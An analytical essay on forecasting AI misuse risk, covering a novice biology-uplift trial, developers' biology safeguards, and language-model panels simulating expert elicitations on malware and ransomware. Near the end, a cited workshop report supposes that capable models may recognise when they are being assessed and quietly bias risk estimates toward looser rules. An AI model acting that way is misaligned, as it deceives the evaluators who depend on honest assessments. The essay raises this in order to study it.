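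The second error partly concerns biology, where the scientists' relevant knowledge didn't help them enough. A virologist can say which steps a virus requires but may not know how often a student who has never held a pipette will complete them in eight weeks. The virologist also may not know how well a novice can get useful answers out of a chatbot, which hardly anyone had measured in 2025.

Both errors could have come from one mistaken belief, that an AI would need a virologist's abilities to do as well as a virologist on the test. People who believed this would have thought AI was years away from passing, and once it had passed, they would have expected it to help a novice nearly as much as a virologist working alongside them. This is a guess, since the panels contained different people and their reasons may have varied. If it is right, the first panel's 1.5% is best read as the risk with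 an AI that can do what virologists do, not with one that merely passes the test.

For the molecular machine, the assumption of "a million AI workers, each as good as a competent chemist" could contain the same confusion, because an AI may be as good as a chemist at planning an experiment and much worse at helping someone carry it out. The analyst should describe what the AI can do in the laboratory separately from how well it answers questions.

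Superforecasters made the first error too, and asking them instead would have reduced the second but not removed it. The better lesson for analysts is to ask about intermediate results that somebody will soon measure. The second panel's forecasts were useful because a trial was about to test them, but nobody has found a comparable check on the 0.3% figure.

### Was the AI's advice wrong?

Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models were not good enough yet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from SecureBio and RAND, supports the second view for one important task. The researchers compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks.

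A later analysis examined the part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, choosing the right materials and method. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so poor manual skill seemed to explain most of the failures. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

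If all 60 people who requested any materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. They would still have needed to complete the other two core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Future trials could therefore find a larger effect, and the panel's forecast of 7% for 2026 may be too low. But the reanalysis doesn't measure whether novices with better advice complete more of the work.

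Other results from the past year also depend on how close the task is to real laboratory work. In a February 2026 trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered biology questions and wrote code on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but AI made no clear difference on one set of long written virology answers.

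The UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This is a large effect, but it measures whether people could write a plan, not whether they could carry it out in a lab. Active Site's participants also got further at the start of their tasks with AI, but most still didn't finish.

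Professional scientists seem to face a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests, which use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. A panel asked to assume a high score on the new test might have a better idea of how much the AI could help someone working in a lab, although the test is still done on a computer.

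### What developers and governments have done

AI companies have acted on the risk, but they mostly cite their own tests as the reason. Anthropic added stronger protections against misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, which was later one of the models in Active Site's trial. The company called this a precaution, taken because its evaluations could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to people with a basic scientific education who tried to make such weapons.

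The trial doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. Anthropic was asking whether it could rule out a dangerous amount of help, and a trial with nine finishers could not have ruled it out either. But a forecast could have estimated how much harm the protections would prevent, which the evaluations did not do. That estimate matters because the protections also interrupt people with harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that switches users to a less capable model when they ask certain biology questions. In August 2026, the company cut these switches by about 85%, mainly to avoid interrupting people with ordinary health questions. Forkast reports that virology questions still go to the weaker model, and that Anthropic acknowledges in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help.

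Righetti shows how a forecast could be used in such a decision. The additional $100 billion in expected yearly damage would match the level that OpenAI's safety framework defines as severe harm, and the risk would move into a more worrying category under frameworks such as the UK's National Risk Register. These comparisons are Righetti's, not OpenAI's or the British government's.

So far, the forecasts have been most useful for interpreting the trial, because without them people could have said afterwards that they had expected the result. One of the trial's authors writes, in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, that surprise at the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave a first measurement of what novices can do without AI, which specialists had long disputed.

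The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running, so companies can't wait for a trial like this before each release. METR's author proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for every model.

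The author also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance which results would make them switch the safeguards on. Before the next trial, a panel could help with that decision by estimating the risk if 10%, 25% or 50% of novices succeeded with AI, and the company could publish the figure at which it would act.

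## Language models as members of the panel

A human panel takes months, and new AI models can make its estimates out of date soon afterwards. When that happens, or when a critic disputes an assumption, there is seldom money to bring the experts back. Some researchers have therefore tried putting language models on the panel. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to rerun the five questions of SaferAI's malware pilot in five minutes, for $1.69.

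### Five personas and a mediator

The Scalable Delphi method follows the steps of a Delphi study but uses a language model in every role. The analyst gives five copies of one model the same written question, assumptions and evidence. Each copy also receives a persona, a short description of an expert to imitate. For cyberattacks, the personas were a defender with ten years' experience of spotting intrusions, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

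Each copy separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another copy acts as mediator, summarising the spread of answers and the main arguments for higher and lower numbers without attributing them to a persona. The five original copies then revise or confirm their estimates, and the analyst takes the mean or median. The analyst can also change one sentence of the evidence and rerun the whole study, which few human panels would agree to.

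### Guessing a missing score

Nobody knows the true chance that a given ransomware attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. They used the success rates of AI agents on three security benchmarks: Cybench and BountyBench, which SaferAI had used, and CyberGym, which covers 1,507 software flaws. They removed one score, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing one in a single round.

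With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores. The models had not just memorised the results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the Cybench scores without giving them other scores to compare, the errors were roughly three to four times as large.

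The correlation of 0.97 for GPT-5.1 on BountyBench partly reflects differences between the benchmark's three types of task, since agents are far better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Knowing only the average for each type would be enough to reach 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz also withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation within task types then fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative values may be partly due to the test design, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest, so a panel that guesses near the average will guess too low for strong agents. Telling the panel about the benchmark hardly helped, but naming the agents restored most of the accuracy. The method therefore worked because the models had good information about which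 AI systems are strong, and there is no similarly well-known ranking for a molecular machine.

The panelists' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. The panel's largest errors on CyberGym came when the missing agent was better than every agent it had been shown. Forecasting a technology that nobody has built always poses this problem, because the answer lies outside the range of known examples.

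### Three human studies, run again

The second test compared the models with human panels. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of experts had disagreed about how much an AI that solves security puzzles would help criminals write malware. GPT-5.1's estimates were close to the more worried group's, differing by 5.0 percentage points on average. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, so GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the less worried group's by at least 11.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group.

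For SaferAI's ransomware study, both models stayed close to the human medians on probabilities. They did much worse on open-ended counts, as these second-round medians for the most capable AI in the study show:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The models' stated reasons don't explain the difference. Both listed the same limits on new gangs, such as police action and a crowded market, but one model estimated that these would allow a rise of about 2.7 times and the other about 18 times.

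The third study was a 2019 elicitation in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. Under strong warming, both models' medians for 2050 were only about half the human median of 120 millimetres, although Lorenz and Fritz report that the models stayed close to the humans for early dates and diverged later. For 2300 under the same warming, GPT-5.1's median was still near half the human median, Claude Opus 4.1's was close to it, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The models could have seen the study in training, but they would probably have come closer if they had memorised the answers.

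Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 a few years of newer measurements, and its medians fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that researchers can update a finished study with new evidence in minutes. It is less clear whether the update was sensible. The new figures covered at most six years and differed from the earlier trend by a fraction of a millimetre, yet the estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not say how large the change should have been.

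### A ransom of $165,000 or $550,000

The most useful result came from a disagreement. SaferAI's worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Read literally, this includes victims who pay nothing, and the answer without AI is:

0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

Four of the five simulated experts on each model started from this figure. The human experts started from $550,000, which Lorenz and Fritz treat as reflecting the intended reading of the question. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask about victims who pay, all ten simulated experts gave a starting estimate within 6% of $550,000.

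The mediator's summary made matters worse. One Claude persona had used the intended reading and answered $575,000. After learning that the others were far lower, it cut its answer to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its number and correctly suggested that the others had included the chance of payment in their estimates. Evidently, a model on a panel can abandon a correct answer when the others disagree, as people on panels can.

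The mistake was also hard to find in the written reasons, which for Claude's personas contained only phrases like "modest increases". The $165,000 appeared in the longer reasoning that the model produced before answering, so an analyst who saved only the final explanations would have missed the mistake.

### Two readings of the gap

SaferAI used simulated experts to produce the estimates for eight of its nine types of attack. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and had each one break a benchmark task into steps before estimating how an AI that could solve the task would help criminals. A second round had made little difference in early trials, so SaferAI ran only one. A human security expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

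For the one type of attack that human experts also judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Total damage is calculated by multiplying these factors, so the increase implied by the humans' estimates could be more than ten times that implied by the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also varied less and, unlike the humans, did not become steadily less certain as the assumed AI became more capable.

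The language model's estimates sometimes implied that a more capable AI would give criminals less help, which makes no sense when that AI can do everything the weaker one can. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have reflected how relevant each task seemed rather than how hard it was. The humans had also seen all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give higher estimates for harder tasks. Lorenz and Fritz's results fit the second explanation. They let each persona see its earlier answers, and the estimates in the malware study rose with every harder task.

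Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts resemble the more cautious humans, and that SaferAI's totals may therefore be too low. Lorenz and Fritz don't treat the human answers as the truth, and note that the gaps appear where people are also least certain. Lorenz and Fritz's interpretation fits the evidence better. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's study, and both comparisons use the same nine human experts. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were lower than the humans', while Claude Opus 4.1's were much higher. If two models from one company differ from the same experts in opposite directions, an analyst can't correct for "AI caution" by scaling the numbers up.

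The comparison between GPT-5.1 and the human experts also depends on which average is used. GPT-5.1's estimate of the number of groups with the most capable AI was 27, just over half the experts' first-round mean of 52 but close to their second-round median of 30. The mean was higher because a few experts gave high answers.

### Five personas are not five experts

Five copies of a model learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the ransomware study, different personas on one model initially differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

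If all the panelists' errors are about the same size, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, then a panel of n is worth this many independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between personas were 0.8, a figure invented for illustration, five personas would give about as much information as 1.2 independent experts (5/4.2), and a thousand would give only as much as 1.25. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models, because the final spread within one panel is too narrow. Using models from several companies should help more than adding personas, though these models are also trained on much of the same public text.

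Human panels could develop the same problem. Twelve chemists who consult the same chatbot before their first answers may all pick up the same mistake. The analyst should ask panelists to record which AI tools they used and what for.

### Level with the best human forecasters

AI systems have caught up quickly in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the institute last polled superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

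A direct contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding more bots to a panel can make it worse.

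*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems also held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but compares results like these to exhibition matches. He attributes the AI systems' success mainly to research, because an AI can do reading and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. One system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

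### From months to decades

Contest questions usually resolve within months, and many concern things with a long public record, such as company sales or elections. A system that reads widely and calculates base rates carefully will do well on them. The 1,000-atom machine has hardly any such record. A few chemists hold much of the relevant knowledge, and they may never have published their failed experiments. De Neufville concedes that language models lack the tacit knowledge people get from experience, but thinks this matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. He may be right about elections, where thorough research can replace a feel for politics, but research can't recover the results of failed experiments that nobody wrote down.

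Matching superforecasters is also only a limited point in a model's favor here, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The only direct comparison on questions about the distant future is the ice-sheet study, where the two models' estimates for the year 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. At least one of them must be far off, but nobody will know which for centuries.

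Testing today's models on old forecasts would be quicker but unfair, because their training data includes the outcomes. A model given RAND's questions from 1964, for example, has already been trained on text showing that fusion power did not arrive by 1986. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1964. Such a model would have much less knowledge than a current one, so even a good result might not apply to current models.

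### Asking AI what AI can do

The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a circularity in using language models to estimate the risks of language models. If the models share an error about what AI can do, it will affect every estimate. The report also warns that more capable models may recognise when people are assessing AI and bias their answers. A panel of models biased toward looser rules could understate the danger, and its answers might look no different from an unbiased panel's.

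Outdated training data is a more ordinary problem. GPT-5.1's ends in September 2024, so without newer evidence its estimates of AI would be much like those of a chemist who last tried a chatbot two years ago. Evidence about recent models can correct this, but the estimates then depend heavily on who chose the evidence. An analyst could test for bias by asking a model on the panel the same question about an AI from its own developer, a competitor's AI with the same test scores, and an unnamed one. If the estimates differ, something other than the AI's ability is affecting them.

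Even accurate estimates from language models may not persuade a government, because policymakers are used to relying on named scientists, whom they can question and hold responsible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore recommends combining automated estimates with human oversight and testing them more thoroughly.

### Machines prepare, chemists estimate

One simple way to combine language models with human experts is to publish their answers separately. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, does this for political events in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It shows forecasts from experts, a forecasting community and three AI systems side by side, along with the AI systems' reasons, and Bright Line Watch can compare their accuracy as the events resolve. But readers may give too much weight to a model's confident estimate when it appears beside a scientist's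 hesitant one, so for distant technologies it's better to use the models for supporting work than for estimates.

For the molecular machine, the analyst could first try the questions on models from several companies. If some models take "finished within a day" to include the time to prepare the surface and others don't, the analyst can fix the wording before any chemist sees it. The ransom question shows that this kind of test can work, and running one costs a few dollars. The models could then collect every published attempt to place atoms, including the failures, for a chemist to check against the original papers.

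As with other background figures, the chemists shouldn't see the models' numbers until they have given their own first estimates. A model can then write the best objection to each chemist's reasons. For example, it might point out that a chemist who expects two years of experiments has allowed no time for worn microscope tips. Because the objections come from a model, the chemist can dismiss a bad one without embarrassing a colleague, and junior chemists don't have to raise the good ones themselves. The chemists then discuss the objections and give their final estimates privately.

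Afterwards, the analyst can rerun the models each time a laboratory reports a result. The ice-sheet example suggests the models may overreact to small amounts of new data, so their new numbers shouldn't replace the chemists'. But if models from several companies all shift in the same direction, the analyst has a reason to go back to the chemists with one or two questions instead of organising another three-month study.
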